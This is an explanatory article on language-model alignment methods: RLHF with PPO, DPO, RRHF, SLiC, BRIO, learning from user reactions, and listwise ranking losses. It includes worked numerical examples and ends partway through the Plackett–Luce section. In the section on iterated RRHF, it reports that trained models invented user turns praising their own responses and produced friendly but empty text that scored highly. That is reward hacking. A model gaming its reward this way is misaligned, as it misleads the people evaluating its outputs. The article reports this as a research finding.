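# Aligning language models with ranked responses and user feedback instead of pairwise reward models

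## What are ranked responses and user signals meant to replace?

Aligning a language model means adjusting it so that its responses match what people want. This follows initial training on large amounts of text, which only teaches the model to continue text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, executive orders and stray web-page text. A model with further training answers in two sentences and stops.

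From 2022 the best-known form of that further training was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model to predict those comparisons, then train the language model to write responses that the second model scores highly. Two groups of alternative methods began as attempts to address specific drawbacks of this process. One trains the language model directly on several responses ranked from best to worst. The other uses users' reactions to a response, such as pressing a heart button, asking the same thing again or leaving.

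### The three steps of RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version that Lambert treats as canonical. It turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good responses, and trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to imitate those responses. Training raised the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in a response, given the tokens before it. The result is a *policy* $\pi(y \mid x)$, which is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$.

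In the second step the contractors judged responses instead of writing them. For 33,000 prompts they saw several responses to the same prompt and put them in order of quality. OpenAI used these judgements to train a *reward model*, a fine-tuned language model whose last layer outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ in place of next-token probabilities. The number means nothing by itself. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects it to people's choices:

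$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\succ$ means "preferred to" and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the reward model gives one response a 2 and another a 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the person picked the first response and 1.31 if they picked the second. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and OpenAI shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

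The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted the other contractors' choices 69.6% of the time.

The third step is the reinforcement learning. It used 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Leaving aside an optional extra term that OpenAI used to preserve the model's older skills, the goal is

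$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from the end of the first step. The log-ratio averaged over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the second term is called the *KL penalty*. The constant $\beta$ sets its weight. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and a response scores 2, but the policy is 20 times more likely to produce it than the reference model is. The penalty is $0.1 \times \ln 20 \approx 0.30$, which lowers the score to 1.70. If the policy were 1,000 times more likely to produce it, the score would drop to 1.31.

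*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy drifts away from them. The policy may also collapse to a few high-scoring responses. The penalty reduces these problems but doesn't eliminate them. In *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023), models trained on Stack Exchange questions often learned to repeat their answers even with a reference model in place.

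### What PPO cost

Ouyang and colleagues ran the third step with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. PPO has to judge whether a response did better than expected, and a further network, the *critic* or value model, supplies the expectation. The difference between the reward and the expectation is (roughly) the advantage $\hat{A}$. If the critic expected 1.2 and the response earns 1.7, the advantage is 0.5, and PPO raises the probability of the tokens in that response. To keep each step small, it maximises

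$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A},\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the probability under the updated policy divided by the probability under the policy that wrote the response. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $\hat{A} = 0.5$, the expression stops growing at $\rho = 1.2$, where it equals 0.6. Pushing the probability up any further on the same response gains nothing.

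All this puts at least four models in memory at once:

| Model | Job | During PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (actor) | Writes the responses | Trained |
| Reference model | Anchors the KL penalty | Frozen |
| Reward model | Scores finished responses | Frozen |
| Critic (value model) | Predicts the score to expect | Trained |

Santacroce and colleagues, at Microsoft, estimated that the total was more than three times the memory needed for supervised fine-tuning. For a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, small by the standards of the time, they estimated about 220 GB with one example per batch. A top-end Nvidia A100 card held 80 GB. They judged a full run too demanding to attempt and used LoRA, a technique that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, reducing the memory needed to 68 GB. By late 2023, then, there were ways around the memory problem, at least for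 small models, but tuning remained a problem. In *RRHF*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) complained that PPO has many settings governing its update size, reward design and advantage estimates, and that the outcome is sensitive to them.

### Best-of-n sampling and DPO

*Best-of-n sampling* uses a reward model without reinforcement learning. The language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. Yuan and colleagues tried it with $n = 4$ on Alpaca, an instruction-tuned Llama model. The average reward rose from −1.18 to −0.97, slightly above the −1.03 that Alpaca reached after PPO. The zero point is arbitrary, so the minus signs have no significance. The same reward model both picked the responses and graded them, so the higher score does not necessarily mean better answers. The drawback of this method is that the language model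 must generate $n$ responses to every query for as long as it is in use.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in May 2023, gets rid of the separate reward model. Its starting point is that the penalised objective above has an exact solution. For any reward function $r$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

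In words: take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that they sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But the equation can be turned around to express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

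The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can supply. The quantity $\hat r = \beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ is the *implicit reward* of a response. It measures how much likelier the policy has made that response than the reference model does. Call the preferred response $y_w$ and the other $y_l$, with implicit rewards $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$. The DPO loss is then

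$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \hat r_w - \hat r_l \right)$$

averaged over the dataset. The implicit reward stands exactly where the reward model's score used to stand.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$. Let $\beta = 0.1$, and suppose training makes the preferred response four times as likely and the other response half as likely. The implicit rewards become 0.139 and −0.069, the gap is 0.208, and the loss falls to 0.59. Each pair's gradient is also weighted by $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, which is larger when the implicit rewards favor the wrong response more strongly. This weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.45 after the change. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weighting could cause the model's output to degenerate.

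DPO needs two models, the policy and the reference, and no sampling during training. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat PPO at summarisation and single-turn dialogue. It still needs pairs of responses, and a person or an automated system has to judge which response in each pair is better. According to Lambert, no notable model used DPO until the autumn of 2023, when developers discovered that it needed a lower learning rate.

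Current recipes still combine supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, according to *WildTrace* (2026). Much of the reinforcement learning now rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, DPO on a set of pairs improved the model, while supervised fine-tuning on only the better response from each pair made it worse on every evaluation. The useful information was in the contrast between the two responses, at least for a model that was already well trained.

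### Several responses ranked at once

If models learn from the contrast between responses, a longer ranking gives them more to learn from. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so four responses give six and nine give 36. Longer rankings also take less labeling effort per comparison. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) point out in *LiPO* that a labeler has to read the prompt anyway, and ranking several responses spreads that effort over more judgements.

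In 2022, OpenAI was already having contractors rank four to nine responses per prompt, but its training code then broke each ranking back into pairs. These pairs were less informative than independent ones. Someone who ranks A over B, B over C and C over D has already settled the other three comparisons, so four responses have only 24 possible orders, while six independent yes-or-no judgements would have 64 possible outcomes. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each of the $K$ responses to a prompt appeared in $K-1$ different comparisons. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

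Methods that train on ranked responses did not need a new kind of data. They trained the policy directly on the rankings instead of using PPO, and their main attraction in 2023 was that training needed fewer resources. RRHF, proposed by Yuan and colleagues, needs one or two models in memory, while PPO needs four, though in their main experiments a reward model still ranked the responses beforehand.

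The argument that reinforcement learning needs too much compute has since weakened. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used successor to PPO, has no critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and calculates each one's advantage by comparing its reward with the others'. Borrowing the idea of comparing several responses at once thus reduced the compute that reinforcement learning needs.

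### One response and what the user did with it

The case for learning from users starts from a different complaint, that models learn the judgement of hired annotators instead of the people who use them. OpenAI's contractors had not written the prompts they judged, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a labeler might misread what the user had wanted. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, adds that expert annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, while millions of users have goals and tastes that no guideline anticipates. Preference data is also expensive. Lambert puts budgets for it at $100,000 to $1 million, more than most open projects could afford in 2023. People who use a chatbot leave evidence about its responses for free, but only a company with a popular product can collect it.

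A *user signal* is any recorded user action that a developer treats as evidence about a response. A *reaction* is a deliberate mark on one response, such as a thumbs-up or a heart. *Implicit feedback* is behaviour that the user did not mean as a rating, such as clicking, continuing the conversation, rephrasing, editing or leaving. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives an example of implicit feedback in which a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and replies, "I said YES or NO only."

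Papers differ on what counts as implicit feedback. Han and colleagues call hearts an implicit signal. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, call like and dislike buttons explicit and use "implicit" for behaviour such as repeating a question or skimming the answer. For Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, implicit feedback means mouse movements and gaze. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) uses the term for replies, conversation length and sentiment. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, use it for whatever the user writes next, even a direct judgment such as "Great job!" These uses are all unrelated to DPO's implicit reward.

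Explicit reactions are easy to interpret but rare. About 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot received a heart, and Chang and colleagues cite a figure of 1–3% for the share of users who ever give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The Meta team trained on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts. At one heart per thousand messages, 100,000 separate hearts take about 100 million messages to collect. Implicit feedback is far more common. In 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese assistant, Hong and colleagues counted 65 dislikes, compared with 10,337 repeated questions and 4,773 rephrased ones. But implicit feedback is harder to interpret, since someone who shares a response with a friend may be admiring it or complaining about it. Clicks on links, the signal that search engines relied on, are scarce in chat because users seldom follow the links a chatbot gives.

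Both kinds of signal lack a comparison between two responses to the same prompt, which every method so far has depended on. Some websites show two answers side by side and ask for a vote, but an ordinary assistant shows one, so there is no $y_l$ to put into the DPO loss. Comparing two responses to the same prompt also cancels anything that depends on the prompt alone, as happened with $Z(x)$ above. With a single response, it stays in. Meta's hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often leave one to end a conversation warmly. If a birthday poem gets a heart and a tax answer doesn't, the difference may reflect only the subject.

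One approach is to keep a learned scorer but change what it predicts. Han and colleagues train a reward model on single responses to estimate the probability that a response gets a heart reaction from a user. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chatbots trained on production traffic, describes a separate yes-or-no classifier for most of the signals it covers, and calls how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning an open research question.

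## How does RRHF train a model on ranked responses?

RRHF stands for "Rank Responses to align Human Feedback". Yuan and colleagues, at Alibaba and Tsinghua University, published it in April 2023, a month before DPO. A language model assigns a probability to any response, including responses it did not write. RRHF uses that probability as a score and trains the model to give better responses higher probabilities than worse ones.

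### The loss, step by step

RRHF needs $k$ responses for each prompt $x$. They can come from the policy itself, other language models or people, and both good and bad responses are useful. PPO learns only from responses that its own policy generates during training.

A scorer then gives each response $y_i$ a reward $r_i$. The scorer can be a person, but Yuan and colleagues mostly used a pairwise reward model. Sampling and scoring happen before training, so only the policy has to be in memory during training.

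During training, the policy reads each response and computes its average log-probability per token:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid x,\, y_{i,<t})$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$. If $p_i = -1.2$, the geometric mean of the probabilities the policy gives those tokens is $e^{-1.2} \approx 0.30$.

RRHF divides by length because every extra token multiplies the probability of a response by a number below one. A 20-token response with $p = -1.2$ has a total log-probability of −24, while a 10-token response with $p = -1.5$ has a total of −15. The shorter response has the higher total even though its tokens are less likely on average. If the scorer prefers the longer response, training on totals has to inflate the probability of long text to make up the difference. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) removed the division from a later method that uses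 the same average, and the model then wrote long, repetitive responses. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's, fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

The ranking loss adds up the mistakes in the policy's ordering:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{\text{pairs}} \max\big(0,\; p_{\text{worse}} - p_{\text{better}}\big)$$

The sum runs over all pairs of responses with different rewards, and the better response is the one with the higher reward. A pair costs nothing if the better response has the higher $p$. Otherwise it costs the difference. RRHF then adds an ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the response with the highest reward, $y_{\text{best}}$:

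$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_{\text{best},t} \mid x,\, y_{\text{best},<t})$$

The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}}$, with equal weights. Yuan and colleagues' implementation adds only about 30 lines of code to a standard fine-tuning script.

### A worked example

Suppose a scorer ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the policy gives them $p$ values of −1.2, −0.9 and −1.5.

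| Pair (better, worse) | $p_{\text{worse}} - p_{\text{better}}$ | Loss | Direct effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −0.9 + 1.2 = 0.3 | 0.3 | Raises A, lowers B |
| A, C | −1.5 + 1.2 = −0.3 | 0 | None |
| B, C | −1.5 + 0.9 = −0.6 | 0 | None |

The ranking loss is 0.3, all of it from the pair A–B. Its derivative is −1 with respect to $p_A$, +1 with respect to $p_B$ and zero with respect to $p_C$, so a training step makes A more likely and B less likely. C's probability may still change, because the same weights produce all three probabilities.

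Once A overtakes B, at around −1.05 if they move at the same speed, the ranking loss and its gradient are both zero. The formula doesn't require the better response to lead by a minimum amount, called a *margin*, so a lead of 0.001 is enough.

If C had started at −0.8 instead, all three pairs would be in the wrong order and the loss would be 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.8. B's pair with C would push it up and its pair with A would push it down equally, so the ranking loss would move only A and C, each with twice the force of a single pair. The strength of the push on a response depends on how many of its pairs are out of order, not on how far apart the rewards are, so rewards of 5, 4.9 and 1 produce the same loss as rewards of 5, 2 and 1. RRHF takes a ranked list as input but breaks it into separate pairs, unlike the listwise losses that came later.

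The fine-tuning loss applies only to A. If A has 20 tokens, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}} = 20 \times 1.2 = 24$, which is much larger than the ranking loss of 0.3. Training depends on the slopes of the losses, which are also unbalanced. The fine-tuning loss equals $-20\,p_A$, so with the formulas as written, it pushes $p_A$ up 20 times as strongly as the ranking loss does. The ranking loss mainly matters for B, because it pushes $p_B$ down directly and fine-tuning on the best response does not.

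### BRIO and SLiC

The ranking loss came from research on summarisation. *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) identified a flaw in standard training, which teaches a model to imitate one reference summary per article. A model that did this perfectly would give every other summary a probability of zero, however good it was. Standard training also doesn't teach the model which of two imperfect summaries is better. In the paper's tests, BART, a standard summarisation model of the time, gave the better of two of its own summaries the higher probability only 54.8% of the time.

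Their remedy was to generate several summaries of each article, rank them, and train on

$$\sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\; f(S_j) - f(S_i) + (j-i)\lambda\big)$$

where $S_1$ is the best summary and $f$ is the log-probability divided by a power of the length. The scorer was ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with the reference, so the ranking involved neither people nor a reward model.

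BRIO adds a margin, $(j-i)\lambda$, which grows with the distance between two summaries in the ranking. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and the $p$ values from the example, the loss for A and B would be 0.5 instead of 0.3. The loss for A and C, which are two places apart, would be $-0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1$ even though they are already in the right order, so BRIO would keep pushing their $p$ values apart. Yuan and colleagues left the margin out of RRHF because they got good results without it and $\lambda$ took a long time to tune.

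Liu and colleagues also found that a model trained on the ranking loss alone could no longer write summaries, although it was still good at choosing between them, so they added the usual fine-tuning loss on the reference summary. A weight of 100 on the ranking loss worked best, raising the ROUGE-1 score on news articles from 44.29 to 47.78, compared with 46.01 for a weight of 1. They used ROUGE both to rank the training summaries and to score the final ones, so part of the gain may be specific to ROUGE. In preliminary tests of RRHF, weights of 10 and 100 made results worse.

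SLiC, short for sequence likelihood calibration, is a close relative from Google. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, trained on one better response $y^+$ and one worse response $y^-$ at a time:

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) + \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\big)$$

This is a *hinge loss*, which falls linearly to zero and stays there. The margin $\delta$ is fixed, and the log-probabilities are totals, not averages per token. If A and B both have 20 tokens, their totals are −24 and −18, and with $\delta = 1$ the loss is $1 + 24 - 18 = 7$. It reaches zero only when A is at least $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as likely as B, whereas RRHF's ranking loss reaches zero once they are equally likely.

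In a comparison on four summarisation datasets, this simple pair loss improved ROUGE by 4.27%, while BRIO's loss over the whole list improved it by 3.49%. The extra term that keeps the model close to ordinary fine-tuning mattered less than in BRIO. The gain was 4.06% with such a term and 3.48% without one.

The original SLiC ranked responses by how closely they resembled a reference text. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, May 2023) replaced this with human preferences about summaries of Reddit posts. One version trained directly on the pairs that people had compared. It needed no scorer, but the summaries kept getting longer during training. In the other version, the model wrote eight summaries per post, and an 11-billion-parameter model trained on the human comparisons ranked them. Crowd workers preferred the resulting summaries to those of a much larger PPO model by 66% to 34%. The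 SLiC-HF summaries were slightly longer (37 words against 33), and at equal length the two models did about equally well.

That experiment also tested whether learning from worse responses adds anything to imitating the best one. Crowd workers picked the SLiC summary as the best of four in 73% of cases, compared with 5% for the summary from a model fine-tuned only on the best of the eight samples.

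### RRHF against PPO in 2023

Yuan and colleagues tested RRHF on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a collection of conversations in which people had chosen the better of two responses. They started from three models with 7 billion parameters: LLaMA; Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA; and Alpaca-sft, which they made by fine-tuning Alpaca on the dataset's preferred responses. For each prompt, the starting model generated four responses and the dataset supplied two more, giving six responses and 15 pairs. A public reward model trained on the same dataset scored the responses.

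They generated the four responses in different ways. *Diverse beam search* keeps several of the likeliest continuations and forces them to differ from each other. *Top-p sampling* draws each token at random from the likeliest candidates. Sampling took four to six hours on eight A100 cards, and training about as long again. The table gives average rewards on test prompts, with diverse beam search for RRHF:

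| Starting model | Before training | After PPO | After RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.62 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.03 | −1.03 |
| Alpaca-sft | −1.46 | −1.25 | −1.19 |

With top-p sampling, RRHF raised Alpaca to −0.96. The RRHF figure of −1.03 averages three runs that ranged from −1.05 to −1.01, so its lead of 0.07 over PPO is probably more than noise. But the comparison was not quite fair to PPO, which is sensitive to its settings, because Yuan and colleagues took those settings from a published configuration for a different model. The safest conclusion is that RRHF matched a lightly tuned PPO run with a much simpler setup.

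Human judgements gave a similar result. Crowd workers compared 100 pairs of responses from the Alpaca models trained with RRHF and with PPO. RRHF won 27, lost 25 and tied 48. Yuan and colleagues wrote that RRHF outperformed PPO, but 27 to 25 is effectively a draw. The judgements were also noisy, as any two workers gave the same verdict on only 57.7% of pairs, though they directly contradicted each other on fewer than 16%. RRHF won 59 to 11 against the responses people had preferred in the original dataset.

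In a separate test, a small model (GPT-2) had to complete film reviews so that a classifier rated them as positive. RRHF scored 0.86 and PPO 0.80 without a KL penalty. Fine-tuning alone scored 0.54.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether the ranking loss was necessary by training Alpaca on plain beam-search samples with and without it. The reward rose from −1.18 before training to −1.03 with the ranking loss, but only to −1.14 without it. Imitating the best of six responses, which is all the model does without the ranking loss, therefore produced only about a quarter of the improvement.

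### Does the model learn the ranking?

A model trained with RRHF can also serve as a reward model, because its $p$ values are scores. Yuan and colleagues checked how often it gave the higher $p$ to the response that people had preferred. Accuracy was 61.75% for Alpaca trained with RRHF and 68.49% for the reward model used to train it. Alpaca's accuracy was 45.13% without further training, which is below chance, and only 46.03% after PPO.

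A score of 61.75% is high for a model that writes responses. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of check on well-known models trained with RLHF or DPO, including Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr. Most ordered fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets, including Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data.

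DPO can reduce its loss without correcting the order of two responses. Suppose the reference model makes the worse response ten times as likely as the better one, and training cuts this to twice as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap in implicit rewards is $0.1 \times \ln 5 \approx 0.16$, and the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62 even though the order is still wrong. RRHF has no reference model, and its ranking loss penalizes a misordered pair until the order flips.

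However, a model can learn to rank responses correctly without writing good ones. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and the rate at which judges prefer a model's responses rise together early in training, but move in opposite directions once the policy is far from the reference model.

### The ceiling set by the training samples

Yuan and colleagues tested how much RRHF can improve a model by comparing the trained model's reward with the reward of the best response to each training prompt, averaged over all prompts.

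| Starting model | Source of responses | Average response | Best response | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Diverse beam search and dataset | −2.18 | −1.27 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca | Diverse beam search and dataset | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| Alpaca-sft | Diverse beam search and dataset | −1.49 | −1.11 | −1.19 |
| Alpaca | Plain beam search and dataset | −1.31 | −1.00 | −1.03 |
| Alpaca | Dataset only | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |

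In every row, the trained model scores far above the average training response and slightly below the best, so Yuan and colleagues described RRHF as a "best-of-n learner". RRHF does the sampling once, before training, instead of at every query. The trained model then generates a single response that is roughly as good as the best sample. With top-p sampling, one response from the trained Alpaca scored −0.96, about the same as the −0.97 untrained Alpaca achieved by generating four responses and keeping the best.

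Training on the two dataset responses alone (bottom row) lowered Alpaca's score from −1.18 to −1.31. The better of those two responses averaged only −1.28. LLaMA and Alpaca-sft started from much lower scores and also ended at −1.31. The quality of the samples determined the result, and the starting model mattered only through the samples it wrote.

RRHF's fine-tuning term trains the policy to imitate the best response in the list, and its ranking term falls to zero once the policy ranks the responses correctly. Neither term trains the policy to exceed the best response it has seen. A model can still do slightly better than its samples, as Alpaca-sft did when it trained on plain beam-search samples and scored −1.14, while its best samples averaged −1.15. But a developer who wants a much better model needs better samples.

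One way to get better responses is to repeat the process, with the trained model writing the next round. Over three rounds, the reward of the best samples rose from −0.95 to −0.77 and then −0.65, while the trained model's reward rose only from −1.02 to −0.96 and then −0.94. Yuan and colleagues attributed the widening gap to user turns that the model invented to praise its responses. They cut these turns from the test responses before scoring but left them in the training samples. Sampling continuously from the policy during training raised the reward to 0.34, far past the ceiling, but the responses were friendly and empty.

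This ceiling does not seem to apply to every method that learns from comparisons. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs in which even the better response came from a 3-billion-parameter model. The results matched those from a dataset whose preferred responses came from much stronger models. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose by 5.5 points, even though the 3-billion-parameter model was worse at mathematics than the model being trained. DPO raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one and has no term for imitating the better one. RRHF's ceiling therefore probably comes mostly from its imitation term and its lack of a margin, rather than from ranked data in general.

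### Wombat

Since good samples matter so much, an obvious step was to take them from a stronger model. Alibaba DAMO Academy (2023) did this for Wombat-7B, a research prototype released on 13 April 2023, and used ChatGPT's ratings in place of human preferences. Yuan and colleagues took the 52,000 prompts used to train Alpaca and collected five responses to each: two from ChatGPT and one each from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, LLaMA and Alpaca. ChatGPT then rated each response from 1 to 5 on relevance, correctness, coherence and safety, and the sum of the four ratings was the reward. About 46,000 prompts yielded usable scores. Training Alpaca on this data took four hours on eight A100 GPUs.

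On a set of 80 test questions, Wombat scored 616 points to Alpaca's 567. It also beat a version of Alpaca fine-tuned on ChatGPT's responses, by 612 to 574, which suggests that the ranking helped beyond the access to better text. ChatGPT still beat Wombat by 669 to 548, mainly because of Wombat's weak logical reasoning. In one published example, Wombat was asked to help a six-year-old work out 6 + 7 without giving the answer, but it began its reply with the answer. Wombat's training used ChatGPT's ratings of its own responses and those of weaker models, so any bias ChatGPT had toward its own style would have passed into Wombat.

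### Later tests of the same loss

By 2024, RRHF had become a baseline for newer methods. Meng and colleagues compared it with SLiC-HF and DPO on four models, tuning the settings of each method. These are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent, adjusted for response length:

| Starting model | Before | RRHF | SLiC-HF | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 8.4 | 11.6 | 10.9 | 15.1 | 21.5 |
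| Llama 3 8B, base | 6.2 | 12.1 | 12.3 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 17.1 | 25.3 | 24.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 26.0 | 31.3 | 26.9 | 40.3 | 44.7 |

RRHF improved all four models but did worse than DPO on each. The one exception was the instruction-tuned Mistral, which scored higher with RRHF than with DPO on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of technical questions. The training data contained only two responses per prompt, so RRHF could not benefit from longer rankings.

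SimPO's results help explain RRHF's weakness. SimPO also uses the average log-probability and no reference model, yet it outperformed DPO. It differs from RRHF in having a margin, using a smooth logistic loss instead of a hinge loss, and omitting the fine-tuning term. Setting the margin to zero lowered SimPO's score on the base Mistral model from 21.5% to 16.8%, so the margin that Yuan and colleagues dropped to save tuning time would probably have helped RRHF. Even without the margin, SimPO scored above RRHF's 11.6%, so the hinge loss, the fine-tuning term or both may also have weakened RRHF.

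*Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) examined the components of the loss more directly. It used a variant of RRHF that gives more weight to pairs with a larger gap in reward, and a lower weight (0.1) to the ranking loss as a whole. Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained to add and subtract long strings of large numbers, and judged its own responses to produce the rankings.

| Version | Correct answers |
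|---|---|
| Before training | 10.63% |
| Full loss | 39.75% |
| Without weighting by reward gap | 39.62% |
| Without the hinge (correctly ordered pairs also pushed apart) | 36.56% |
| Without the fine-tuning term | 6.69% |

Without the fine-tuning term, training left the model worse than before, and Liu and colleagues had seen much the same with BRIO. The ranking term contributed little. At its best weight, it added 1.1 points over imitating the best response alone, and weights of 0.5 or more hurt performance. This contradicts the 2023 result, in which the ranking loss accounted for most of the improvement. The scorer may explain the difference. It was a small model whose rankings agreed only weakly with those of a larger one, so the model being trained may have had little to learn from them beyond which response to copy.

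A bad ranking can also do more damage under RRHF than under DPO. On grade-school mathematics problems, where the small model tended to rank responses in the opposite order to the larger model, Hiss and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 67.83% to 55.43% with their RRHF variant. With DPO and the same judge, it rose slightly to 69.34%. They suggest this is because RRHF fits the whole ranking, errors included, while DPO used only the top and bottom responses, and because RRHF has no reference model to limit how far the policy moves.

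## How do listwise losses use the whole ranking?

RRHF breaks a ranked list into pairs, so a given ordering mistake adds the same amount to the loss whether it involves the two best of eight responses or the two worst. A *listwise loss* takes the rest of the list into account. Most of these losses come from web search, where engineers have trained models to order long lists since the early 2000s.

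### Responses as search results

A search engine scores each candidate document for the user's query and sorts the documents by score. *Learning to rank* is the branch of machine learning that trains such scoring functions, using queries whose documents already have grades. In *LiPO*, Liu and colleagues showed that preference training has the same form. The prompt corresponds to the query, the responses to the documents, and the policy to the scoring function. The score $s_i$ of response $i$ is its implicit reward from DPO, and its grade is a label $\psi_i$ between 0 and 1 from people or a reward model.

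Several alignment methods use the same losses as older ranking methods. SLiC's hinge loss matches one from 2002, and the DPO loss is a pairwise logistic loss from 2005 applied to lists of two responses.

The analogy with search is limited because a language model has to write the response, and its user usually sees only one, whereas a search engine sorts documents that other people wrote and shows the user the list. Ranking responses is only a means to writing better ones, and Chen and colleagues found that a model can get better at ranking responses while the responses it writes get worse.

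### The Plackett–Luce model

One example will serve for most of this section. Three responses have the true order A, B, C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's score $s$ | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Label $\psi$ | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The policy wrongly puts B above A. The gaps between the scores are the same as in the RRHF example, where the $p$ values were −1.2, −0.9 and −1.5.

The Plackett–Luce model gives the probability of a complete order. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: a person picks the best response, sets it aside, picks the best of those left, and continues until one remains. At each step, the probability of picking a response is proportional to $e^{s}$. For $K$ responses numbered from best to worst, multiplying the steps gives

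$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

With two responses there is only one choice, and the formula becomes Bradley–Terry.

In the example, the three exponentials are 1.221, 1.649 and 0.905. The probability of picking A first is $1.221/3.775 = 0.324$. Once A is removed, the probability of picking B over C is $1.649/2.554 = 0.646$. The true order, A, B, C, therefore has probability $0.324 \times 0.646 = 0.209$. The order the policy scores highest, B, A, C, has probability 0.251. If all three scores were equal, each of the six possible orders would have probability 0.167.

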